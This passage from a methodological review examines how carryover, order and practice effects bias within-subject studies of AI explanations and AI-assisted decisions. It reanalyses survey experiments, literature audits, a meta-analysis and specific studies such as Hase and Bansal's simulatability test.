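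Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measures for most survey experiments, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. According to figures they cite from Clifford and colleagues, a post-only study needs about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, while a repeated-measures study needs between 200 and 600. If the repeated-measures design shrinks the effect by 20%, to 0.16, the number it needs rises by a little over half, to between about 310 and 940. That is still fewer than the post-only study needs, though only slightly fewer at the upper end. The estimate would also still be a fifth too small, which matters to anyone who wants to know the size of the effect.

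Jordan and colleagues also varied how much other material separated the two measurements, from none to about 20 short survey items. They expected more bias when the questions were close together, but concluded that repeated measures were suitable even then. Placing a few unrelated questions between two conditions may not remove the influence of the first.

### How large the gaps are in published survey experiments

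Published studies usually have no post-only version for comparison, but readers can compare a study's two periods if the data are available. Liu and Zhang tried this with 33 papers that had cited Clifford and colleagues and used a within-subject design. They could estimate a carryover gap for only eight. In 14 others, everyone had the same first exposure, so unequal carryover did not arise. The remaining 11 did not fit the analysis or lacked usable data, such as the order in which people saw the conditions.

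Six of the eight papers had a significant pooled estimate. To these six, Liu and Zhang added the papers by Clifford and colleagues and by Jordan and colleagues, for a total of eight papers with 25 comparisons. Ignoring direction, the gap averaged 0.352 times the pooled estimate. On average, it would have had to be 1.168 times the estimate to make the result non-significant.

These averages support Liu and Zhang's conclusion that unequal carryover is unlikely to have created most of the effects, but the papers varied considerably. In one paper with 24 participants, the estimated gap was 0.518 times the pooled estimate, above the threshold of 0.434. However, that gap shrinks the effect, so correcting for it would strengthen the result. The average gap was in this direction in five of the eight papers.

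The figure of 0.352 is also less precise than it looks. Averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps gives a positive number even if every true gap is zero, because chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. The variances that Liu and Zhang report imply that a typical gap in seven of the papers has a standard error of about 0.4 to 1.3 times the pooled estimate. Most of the gaps in those papers are smaller than their standard errors, so they could be due to chance alone, but the true gaps could also be substantial.

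The data from Jordan and colleagues are the exception, with nearly 3,000 people per comparison and a typical standard error of about 0.25. This paper was the best able to measure carryover gaps, and its gaps were the largest of the eight papers, averaging 0.70 times the pooled estimate in size. They were still far below the paper's threshold of 1.765, so the direction of its effects is secure, but their size remains uncertain.

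### How far the survey results apply to AI explanations

Survey experiments benefit from large samples and random assignment to designs, and their findings about precision apply to any study that tests people twice. Their estimates of the gap between designs apply less well to tests of explanations, because an explanation is meant to teach people about the model, whereas rewording a question teaches respondents nothing new about welfare.

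The experiments in the previous section suggest that gaps can be much larger when people learn from a tool or pick up its errors. The table gives each gap as a multiple of the pooled estimate, negative where pooling makes the effect look smaller and positive where pooling makes it look larger.

| Study | Outcome | Gap divided by pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey papers reanalysed by Liu and Zhang | Mostly opinions | 0.35 on average, ignoring direction |
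| Truss and colleagues | Perceived understanding | About 0 |
| Truss and colleagues | Trust | +1.3 |
| Gajos and Mamykina | Nutrition decisions, explanation only | −1.3 |
| Vicente and Matute | Errors on images the AI misjudged | −1.5 |
| Bauer and colleagues | Investment decisions | −2.9 |

These figures are not equally reliable. Vicente and Matute measured their gap in a counterbalanced experiment, and results from a separate group that worked alone throughout support it. The figures for the nutrition and investment experiments are estimates of what a counterbalanced study would have found, based on how much people retained afterwards. The figure for trust may be due to chance. Researchers designed the last three experiments to look for lasting effects, so the gaps they found are probably larger than in a typical explanation study.

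The gap averages about a third of the pooled estimate in political surveys, but that average may not hold for explanation studies. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the gap was −1.5 times the pooled estimate, which means that the true effect was 1.75 times the pooled estimate.

The reassurance about the direction of effects transfers better, but only for some results. When people retain part of what a tool gave them, it holds for significant benefits and harms, but not for findings that the tool makes no difference. It also does not hold for ratings of trust and fairness, because a contrast effect inflates the difference. A study could therefore overstate how much people like an explanation and understate how much it helps them, with the same participants in the same session.

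### Reading the same scans twice

In studies of AI in radiology, each radiologist often reads the same scans with and without AI, so that the AI doesn't look better than it is just because it was used on easier scans. This creates an additional problem, because a radiologist who remembers a scan may also remember the diagnosis. To prevent this, researchers usually separate the two readings by a washout of several weeks and change the order of the scans.

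A washout may work better here than in most studies of explanations, because a radiologist who reads hundreds of other scans in the meantime will probably forget any particular one. Truss and colleagues had no comparable protection when they showed people the same seven charts twice in a session with a median length of 15 minutes. But radiologists can carry over more than the memory of a scan. Working with AI may also teach them to check a part of the lung that is easy to miss, or encourage a habit of searching less carefully. Both would affect how they read new scans.

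An invented example shows how much a washout can achieve. Suppose radiologists find 70% of tumours alone and 80% with AI, a true benefit of 10 points. If they read the scans with AI first and then alone on the same day, their unaided score rises by 2 points because they remember particular scans, and by another 4 because they have learned in general where to look. Reading alone first doesn't affect their later reading with AI.

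| | Unaided reading after AI | Carryover gap | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings on the same day | 76% | −6 points | 7 points |
| Washout long enough to forget the scans | 74% | −4 points | 8 points |
| Washout that also removes the lesson | 70% | 0 | 10 points |

A washout of a few weeks probably can't do better than the second row, since radiologists are unlikely to unlearn a useful way of searching. Using different scans in the two sessions would produce the same 8 points without a wait, but chance differences in difficulty between the sets would make the estimate less precise unless researchers balanced them.

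Experiments outside radiology suggest that the general component can be large. The property experts in Bauer and colleagues' study applied their new beliefs to a city they had not yet priced. In the Polish colonoscopy study, memory of earlier cases cannot explain the fall in unaided detection, because every examination involved a new patient. If regular use of AI caused that fall, a washout aimed at memory of individual images would not have prevented it.

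The Polish doctors also kept using AI on other days, and the same problem can arise in radiology studies. Radiologists whose hospitals use AI keep working with it during the washout, so their habits of relying on such systems may grow stronger even though they don't use the study's own AI for several weeks. Radiologists from hospitals without AI avoid this problem, but they may use it differently from people who have worked with it for years.

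Researchers can test whether a washout has removed memory of the scans by having a radiologist read a mix of old and new scans without AI in the second session. The old scans are ones the radiologist has already read with AI, and the new ones are equally difficult. If accuracy is 76% on the old scans and 74% on the new ones, memory of particular scans is still adding 2 percentage points. This is a better test than asking radiologists which scans they recognise, because a scan can seem unfamiliar and still prompt the right answer.

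Some carryover could remain after the washout even if radiologists were equally accurate on old and new scans. In the example, a radiologist who has forgotten every scan scores 74% on both sets, while one who had never used the AI would score 70%. Detecting that 4-point difference requires a second group of radiologists who read without AI in both sessions.

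## What surveys of published studies say about how common the problem is

Carryover can distort a result only if the result compares conditions that the same people went through. We call such results exposed. In the loan study, the comparison of accuracy with and without explanations is exposed if all 40 people did both, but not if 20 people did each. One paper can contain both exposed and unexposed results. In a mixed study, for example, the comparisons within people are exposed, but the comparisons between groups are not.

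Exposed results fall into three classes, depending on what the researchers did about order:

- Fixed order: everyone goes through the conditions in the same sequence, so nobody can separate the effect of the tool from practice or fatigue.
- Pooled only: the researchers counterbalance the order but report a single estimate from all periods. Practice cancels out if it is the same in both orders, but half of any carryover gap remains in the estimate.
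- Checked: the researchers counterbalance the order and also report a first-period estimate, or calculate how large a gap would overturn the result.

A single paper can handle order differently for different tasks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) had people do cybersecurity tasks both alone and with a language model. It randomized which came first for spotting phishing emails, but used a fixed order for the harder task of detecting network intrusions, partly to avoid tiring the participants. A fixed order doesn't reduce fatigue, because people do the same amount of work in either order, and it means that fatigue from the first condition always affects the same second condition.

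Pooled-only studies sometimes include a test that can be mistaken for a check for carryover. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), 81 people played three negotiation games in a counterbalanced order. Average scores were 0.556 in the first game, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third, with no significant differences. The researchers took this as a sign that counterbalancing had dealt with order effects. However, their test averages over the conditions at each position, so it measures a period effect, which counterbalancing would remove from the comparison anyway.

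The loan study shows how such a test can miss unequal carryover. With carryover of 6 points from the explanations and 2 from the control condition, average accuracy was 65% in the first period and 69% in the second. If both conditions had carried over 4 points, the averages would still have been 65% and 69%, but the pooled estimate would have been correct instead of 2 points too low.

Truss and colleagues' study of written explanations counts as one that checked for order or carryover effects, because they planned a separate analysis of the first half of the session. Liu and Zhang want such checks to become routine.

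An exposed result may still be unbiased. Even a pooled-only estimate is correct if average carryover is the same from both conditions. A count of exposed results therefore shows how much of the literature depends on that assumption, not how much of it is wrong.

### How many studies are exposed

The broadest survey of human studies of AI explanations, by Rong and colleagues, covers 97 papers published over five years at leading conferences on human-computer interaction and machine learning. Slightly more than 55% used between-subject designs, around 30% within-subject and about 15% mixed.

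All the within-subject papers are exposed to order and carryover effects, but a mixed-design paper may not be, because it may vary the explanation only between people. One mixed study in the survey gave explanations to some people and not to others, then showed everyone in the explanation group several types of explanation. Only its comparison of the types is exposed. The share of exposed papers is therefore between 30%, if no mixed study compared explanation conditions within people, and 45%, if all of them did. The survey's list of papers under each design gives almost the same range, from 30 to 43 of the 97.

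Even the upper figure could be too low, because a study labeled between-subject can still include a within-subject comparison. Rong and colleagues list a simulatability study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal as between-subject, although its participants predicted a model's outputs both before and after they saw explanations.

A review limited to saliency maps gives a much wider range. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) covers 68 user studies of these maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's classification. Of these studies, 22% used a purely within-subject design and nearly half used a mixed design. The share of studies exposed to these effects could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 69%, or up to 75% if the four studies with an unspecified design were also exposed.

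Mixed designs are hard to classify because a study can count as mixed without showing anyone two explanation conditions. For example, each person might see both correct and incorrect predictions, while the saliency maps vary only between groups. Müller published a table of the factors each study varied within people, which other researchers could use to narrow the range.

Studies of algorithmic advice provide a third comparison. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Their counts imply that at least 139 trials, or 51%, were exposed:

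- In 66 trials, people or groups went through the conditions in a randomly assigned sequence.
- In 52 trials, researchers switched the algorithm on and off between individual cases or blocks of cases.
- In 21 trials, people did each task without the algorithm and then repeated it with the algorithm.

The last 21 are fixed-order designs. Two other trials introduced the algorithm to different groups at different times, which also involves some within-person comparison.

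| Review | Studies | Within-subject | Mixed | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers on explanations | 30% | 15% | 30–45% |
| Müller | 68 studies of saliency maps | 22% | 47% | 22–69% |
| Wang and Baiocchi | 274 trials of algorithmic advice | 51% | Not a category | About 51% |

The third row shows that exposure remains common in recent experiments on people who work with AI. It does not measure exposure in explanation research, because these trials compared advice with no advice and more than half were in medicine.

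Forty-six of the trials mixed assisted and unassisted cases one by one, so each person's first period lasted only one or a few cases. A first-period estimate would discard nearly all the data, so reanalysing the first period could not move most of these trials into the checked class.

### Sample sizes

Studies exposed to order and carryover effects also tend to be small. Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, found a median of 40 participants in 21 within-subject studies and 98 in 20 between-subject studies. The averages were closer, at 113 and 106, because a few within-subject studies were very large. They searched the literature in 2016, and studies have grown larger since then. Rong and colleagues report an average of around 350 non-expert participants in between-subject experiments.

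A sample of 40 can be large enough for a pooled estimate, because each person does both conditions. But a researcher who doubts the pooled estimate and uses the first period alone has only 20 people per condition. In the loan study, the pooled estimate would have about a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point effect if nothing carried over, while the first-period estimate would have about a 60% chance.

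Researchers could plan for this by choosing a sample large enough for the first-period estimate, but few explain their sample size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies of explanations, published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of these, 194 (88%) did not justify their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

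The missing calculations do not prove that the samples were too small, though papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. Peters and Carman also did not separate within-subject from between-subject studies. A power analysis helps with carryover only if it covers the right estimate, because a sample large enough for the pooled estimate may be far too small for the first-period estimate.

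### How often researchers deal with carryover

No published review appears to record how many explanation studies counterbalance their conditions, or how many of those examine carryover. The share of exposed studies in each of the three classes is therefore unknown. Rong and colleagues recommend a random order of conditions and cite a study that used a Latin square (a balanced subset of the possible orders), but do not count the studies that followed either practice. Müller coded 70 variables for each study, but not the order of conditions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a 2025 survey, criticises the rigour of many user studies and calls for standard reporting guidelines.

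*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) records how studies in a neighbouring field ordered their conditions. It covers research on people who use language models to generate ideas, including 43 papers with user studies. Six papers used every possible order equally often, two gave each participant a random order, and two used a Latin square. The review lists no counterbalancing technique for at least one within-subject study. A similar table for explanation studies would show which results came from a fixed order and which were counterbalanced, but not whether a study checked for order effects or only pooled its results across orders.

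Wang and Baiocchi came closer to counting checks by recording whether each trial examined how the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or what remained after the algorithm was taken away. Only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) did either. Even if all 51 were among the 139 exposed trials, the other 88 (63%) did neither. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 51 were presumably between-subject trials that tracked changes over time.

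These figures are approximate. An AI research tool, Elicit, searched for and screened the papers and did the initial data extraction. One of the researchers then checked its work, changing the recorded design in 95 cases and the entry on repeated exposure in 36.

A study that tests for carryover may also be unable to rule it out. Wang and Baiocchi describe a field experiment in which a judge made pretrial release decisions with and without an algorithm's help. The researchers tested whether help on earlier cases affected later decisions and found no evidence that it did, but acknowledged that their test might have lacked statistical power.

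### The audit in software engineering

The most detailed audit of how researchers handle carryover comes from software engineering, where many small experiments also have people try one tool or technique and then another. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) examined 67 such experiments from 48 papers. The median experiment had 21 participants, most of them students.

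They looked for four threats to a valid conclusion: practice or fatigue, an order of conditions that happens to be favourable, carryover, and differences between people. They judged studies against guidelines published in 2015 by Sira Vegas and two colleagues, which recommend a statistical model with a term for each threat. The abstract says researchers addressed 29.5% of the threats properly, but the detailed results show that they modelled 23.8% and tested another 4.5% separately, for a total of 28.3%. Either way, researchers dealt adequately with fewer than a third of the threats by this standard.

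Carryover received the least attention in the analyses:

| What the researchers did about carryover | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Included it in the main statistical model | 2 (3%) |
| Tested it separately | 6 (9%) |
| Acknowledged it without analysing it | 17 (25%) |
| Ignored it, or claimed that the design made it negligible | 42 (63%) |

Researchers modelled practice and fatigue in 36% of the experiments. Only three experiments had a washout period. It lasted 30 minutes in one and a day in another, and the paper on the third did not give a length.

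The 3% figure does not mean that researchers mishandled carryover in the other 97%. In a study with two conditions and two orders, the data cannot distinguish carryover from some other explanations, so adding a carryover term to the model does not solve the problem. Frattini and colleagues note that the 2015 guidelines accept simply acknowledging carryover, especially when the design cannot separate it from other threats. Some of the 17 experiments in the third row may therefore have met the guidelines. The six separate tests, however, may have offered little protection, because tests for carryover have little power in small studies. The clearest failures are in the last row, where researchers either gave readers no warning or falsely reassured them.

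The sample probably makes software engineering look better than it is. Frattini and colleagues included only papers that cited the 2015 guidelines, so the researchers behind those papers had at least come across advice on carryover. Frattini and colleagues expect papers that do not cite the guidelines to do worse, and regard their results as an upper limit for the field. Practice has improved since an earlier review, which found that none of 38 papers had dealt with carryover in the analysis.

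That upper limit does not apply to explanation research. Many researchers who test explanations come from psychology or human-computer interaction and may have had more training in experiments with people. They also publish in different places, with different reviewers. They might therefore handle carryover better, but nobody has measured this. The tasks are still similar in that participants cannot unlearn what they learned in an earlier period, whether it was a programming test technique or what an explanation revealed about a model.

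### Risk of bias and the size of reported effects

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides evidence that flawed studies tend to exaggerate the benefits of explanations. This meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks in which people chose between options and could be right or wrong. Studies exposed to order or carryover effects might seem likely to exaggerate the benefits too.

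People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that benefit came from the predictions, since adding explanations to them improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

Haag then rated each study with RoB 2, a standard tool for assessing the risk of bias in randomised trials. In the comparison with predictions alone, riskier studies reported larger benefits:

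| Risk of bias | Benefit of adding explanations to predictions |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Some concerns | 0.11 standard deviations |
| High | 0.28 standard deviations |

The differences between these groups were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. But only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the others in their tasks or explanations. The pattern also did not appear in the comparison with people who worked alone. There, the benefit was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

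These results don't measure carryover. The ratings covered how researchers assigned people to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, outcome measurement and selective reporting. Haag had already excluded studies in which people went through several kinds of decision support, because learning and carryover would make their estimates hard to compare with between-subject ones. The high-risk studies in the meta-analysis reported larger benefits, but carryover could have the opposite effect. If people retain something useful from an explanation, a study open to carryover understates the explanation's benefit.

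Haag excluded 47 articles for an unsuitable design, the criterion that covers these within-subject studies, and kept only 27. These counts do not give a rate for the whole field, because Haag also excluded articles for other reasons, such as the lack of a control group. But avoiding carryover entirely means setting aside a large part of the research on whether explanations improve decisions.

The small average benefit also makes the choice of design harder. A study with two separate groups would need about 3,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Under the assumptions of the loan example, a within-subject study would need about 970. But a carryover gap of 0.09 standard deviations would change its pooled estimate by half the true effect.

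Future meta-analyses could still include the first period of exposed studies that were counterbalanced, because that period is an ordinary between-subject comparison. This requires researchers to publish their results separately for each order.

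## Order and practice in published tests of explanation methods

Some researchers test explanations by measuring how well people do a task without them, then showing the explanations and measuring again. The gain includes any improvement from practice, which researchers can subtract only if another group does the task twice without explanations.

### Predicting a model before and after its explanations

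Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early test of this kind that later researchers have both copied and criticised. They asked whether explanations help people predict what a model will output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from five methods:

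- LIME lists the features that mattered most to a prediction and gives each a weight.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction.
- The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction changes.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case and the features behind the match.
- The composite method combines the other four.

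The forward test had four phases:

1. People studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and the correct answers, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They went through the same items twice, with explanations only the second time.

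Hase and Bansal's forward test cannot separate the effect of explanations from that of practice, because all ten groups (five methods for each of two datasets) saw explanations before or during the second round. Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the final phase is "attributable only to the addition of explanations", but by then people had also studied the examples for longer, tried the same cases once and gained more experience with the task.

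The table shows the change in accuracy between rounds, in percentage points, with significant changes in bold. The first two columns and the last two divide the same 2,166 responses in different ways. The bottom row is an average weighted by the number of responses.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
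| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Average | +1.8 | +4.4 | −0.1 | +6.1 |

The largest gain was 11.25 points (95% confidence interval ±8.83), for LIME on income records. If a second attempt without explanations would have raised accuracy by 4 points, LIME's own contribution would be 7.25 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 16.1. The prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test would fall from 9.5 to 5.5 points, and neither result would be statistically significant. A practice gain of 2.4 points would be enough to remove significance from the LIME result, and 1 point would be enough for the prototype result.

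All five methods were scored on a second attempt, so a large practice effect should have raised all of their scores. In the forward test the average change was about zero, which suggests that practice added little, unless fatigue or confusing explanations cancelled it out. In the counterfactual test all five methods showed a gain, either because every method helped a little or because people did better the second time.

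Comparing the methods with each other avoids most of the problem, because everyone had the same amount of practice. LIME's gain on income records was about 8 points larger than the average for the other four methods. But the difference could be anywhere from −2 to 18 points, based on a rough calculation from the reported intervals. Some of it may also be due to chance, because LIME was singled out as the best of five methods.

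Hase and Bansal considered regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score badly by chance to do better next time. They found that the largest gains mostly came from groups that had started above average, which made this explanation unlikely. That check doesn't rule out practice, which can also raise the scores of people who start high.

Practice is less of a threat to the many null results, because it can make a method look helpful but can't hide a real benefit. Subtracting 4 points for practice would lower the composite method's change on income records from +0.3 to −3.7 points. Fatigue in the last phase could hide a benefit, however, and so could people remembering their first answers and repeating them. The intervals are also wide enough that the experiment could have missed a useful effect. For the composite method on income records, the interval runs from about −10 to +11 points.

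Ten people took a second test with a different dataset and explanation method, which helped bring the total to 39 usable tests. They already knew the format, so they may have scored higher at the start and improved less with practice than newcomers did. They may also have used ideas from the first explanation method while working with the second. No one appears twice in the same group, but leaving out the repeat tests would remove about a quarter of the data.

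#### Why researchers put the control condition first

*From Overload to Convergence* defends this fixed order in its negotiation study by arguing that people cannot return to a true baseline state of mind once they have seen the tool's strategic insights. This is a good argument against testing the tool first, but participants still have more practice by the time they use it.

In the two-period model, people who start in the control condition improve on average by τ + (π₂ − π₁) + δ₀, where τ is the tool's effect, π₂ − π₁ is the change in the baseline, and δ₀ is the carryover from the control condition. A group that stayed in the control condition for both periods would improve on average by the last two terms alone, so subtracting its gain would leave τ. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, such a group would have studied the 16 examples twice without explanations.

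### A separate group for each method

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised Hase and Bansal's fixed order because its learning effects could heavily bias the results. They gave each of their own participants only one condition.

"What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand" reports three experiments with image classifiers. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which is hard for a layperson. In the third, it often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

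Each experiment had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps called saliency maps from different explanation methods. One group saw no explanations, and the last saw heatmaps of whatever tends to catch the eye in an image, unrelated to the model. This last group could show whether people do better merely because a heatmap makes the task more engaging.

Participants all completed three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. The new images had no explanations, so participants could not get the answer from a heatmap. They could still look at the latest five examples, so they had less need to memorise them.

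The group without explanations shows how much people can improve on their own:

| Accuracy without explanations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Leaves | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |

Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 7.2 points for huskies and wolves and by 8.5 points for leaves, but did not change for foxes. A practice gain of 4 points in a before-and-after test is therefore plausible. The gain might be smaller in Hase and Bansal's experiment, because their participants studied the same examples again, while Colin and colleagues showed new ones in every round.

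The leaves experiment shows how a comparison over time could mislead. In the last round, people who saw heatmaps from a method called Gradient × Input predicted the model correctly 79.5% of the time. That is 9.4 points above the first-round score of the group without explanations, but only 0.9 points above that group's last-round score. Nearly all of the apparent 9.4-point gain would have come from seeing more examples.

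Colin and colleagues write that using different people for each condition removes any learning effect. People in both the test and comparison groups still learn during the three rounds, but the gain from practice cancels out if it is the same in both.

Some heatmaps helped by this stricter standard. For huskies and wolves, people who saw heatmaps from the Grad-CAM method reached 84.1% accuracy in the last round, 21 percentage points more than people without explanations. Three of the six methods significantly improved predictions in that experiment and three did so for leaves, but none did for foxes. The irrelevant heatmaps lowered accuracy slightly for huskies and wolves and raised it slightly for leaves, so there is little sign that engagement alone produced the benefits.

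The study is weaker on how it assigned participants to conditions. Colin and colleagues say participants were "split" between the conditions but don't say that the split was random. The three analyses also covered only 723 of the 1,150 participants. One of the screening checks took place during the main task, so the groups could have become less comparable if more people failed it in some conditions than in others.

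Separate groups were affordable because the participants were online workers who finished in less than ten minutes. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one more method costs about $50 per experiment. Later researchers can also compare a new method with the existing groups, although people recruited years apart may differ.

### Two styles of explanation in one session

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used separate groups for some comparisons and the same people for others. Their simulated AI judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat, and explained its judgement with either photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

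Buçinca and colleagues tested two styles of explanation in two experiments. In one, 183 people used the explanations to predict what the AI would decide. They saw 12 plates of food with each style, and the order of the styles was random. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments of the fat content of each plate. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, half of the plates in each style. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the styles for this last group.

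People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations. The groups were separate, so carryover from one condition to the other cannot affect this comparison. The difference is still less certain than the p-value of 0.02 implies, because the degrees of freedom show that the test treated all 2,016 answers as independent. Those answers came from only 84 people, 19 of whom worked without explanations.

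Carryover could bias the comparison between the two styles. When the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 63% of the time with photographs of similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists. The *t* statistic is about 2.65, so by Liu and Zhang's formula a carryover gap of about 8 points would make the difference non-significant, but only if the ingredient lists had the more lasting benefit. If the photographs taught people to notice the AI's mistakes and they stayed alert when they moved on to the ingredient lists, the true difference would be larger than the 15 points observed.

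The trust ratings are less robust. People trusted the AI slightly more when shown similar plates if they had to predict its decisions (3.55 against 3.40 out of 5), but more when shown ingredient lists if they made the decisions themselves (3.68 against 3.44). A contrast effect of about 0.05 points in the first case and 0.09 in the second would be enough to make these differences non-significant, and it could easily be that large because each person rated both versions.

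Contrast alone would not explain why people preferred a different style in each task, because they could compare the same two styles in both. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The reversal is therefore more convincing than the size of either difference.

Every participant encountered the AI's mistakes at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, three in each half of the session. This prevented one style from receiving more mistakes than the other, but the results apply to one particular pattern of early and late errors.

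### Deciding, seeing the AI's advice and deciding again

Many experiments apply the before-and-after test to every case. People decide alone, then see the advice and can revise their answer. Psychologists call this procedure a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better*, for example, people also rated their confidence before and after the advice.

Within each case, the answer without advice always comes first. Researchers cannot counterbalance this order because people can't forget advice they have just read. The difference in accuracy between the two answers therefore includes the effect of reconsidering. Suppose people are right 60% of the time at first and 68% after the advice. If people who reconsider without advice reach 62%, the advice accounts for 6 of the 8 percentage points.

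The effect of a second look matters less when a study tests whether explanations make advice more useful. Researchers can give one group advice with explanations and another group advice alone. Both groups decide twice, so any gain from reconsidering cancels out in the comparison if it is the same for both groups.

But making people commit to an answer first may change how they respond to the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* by randomly assigning 298 participants to see an AI's advice immediately or to give their own answer first. Within each version, one group saw explanations and another did not, and each participant experienced only one of the four combinations.

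Participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was right about 11 of them. Its explanations highlighted the three facts about a student that best supported its prediction. All participants saw the same students in random order and did not learn during the task whether their judgments were right.

People who answered first accepted wrong advice more often, both with and without explanations. Their odds of accepting it were an estimated 1.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 61%.

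The procedure also changed the effect of explanations on average trust, measured on a five-point scale:

| | Advice at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Predictions and explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Effect of explanations | −0.16 | +0.14 |

Judging by the reported spreads, neither effect is clearly different from zero on its own, but the difference between them was significant in the main analysis. A study that used only one of the procedures could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about whether explanations raise trust.

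Earlier research suggested the opposite about over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which answering first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had to answer first. Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, described earlier, also found a larger immediate benefit from recommendations with explanations when people answered first, though the figures being compared came from separate experiments.

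Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Another possibility is that people who answer first see how often the AI agrees with them and therefore trust it more in later cases. That would be an order effect across cases, and the researchers could test for it by comparing how often people accepted wrong advice early and late in the task.

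The disagreement may also come from the tasks. The Bremen result depends on only four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, and the participants' decisions had no real consequences, so it does not show that answering first generally increases over-reliance. Still, it gives researchers good reason not to treat answering first as a neutral way to measure reliance, especially if people will see the AI's advice immediately in practice.

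### Tests of explanations written by language models

Recent studies increasingly test explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. The designs vary as much as they did in 2020.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, followed Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design. In the first phase, their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In an example pair, the questions are whether a cheetah could outrun a car and whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its reasoning.

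Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the experiment had no group that repeated the task without explanations, so practice could account for the whole improvement. A difference this small could also be due to chance.

Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Practice may also have contributed to this rise, as may the contrast with the earlier phase, in which people had visibly less information. Whatever the cause, the gap between the two measures is a reason for caution, because people became much more confident without predicting much better.

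*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) mixed its conditions from question to question instead of presenting them in a fixed order. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a supposed AI called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once. The combinations were randomly assigned to the questions, which appeared in random order.

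People agreed with Theta's correct answers without sources 78.2% of the time when it gave an explanation and 67.2% when it didn't. They could still carry over what they learned about Theta from one question to the next, even though the order was random. For example, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and someone who noticed this might have become suspicious of later answers without explanations.

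The main statistical model in that study had no term for a question's position, so it estimated one average effect across the session. Using only each person's first question would remove carryover, but it would leave about 39 people per combination, and the standard error of the 11-point difference would be about 10 points. A useful check in this design would so have to measure how the effect changes over the eight questions.

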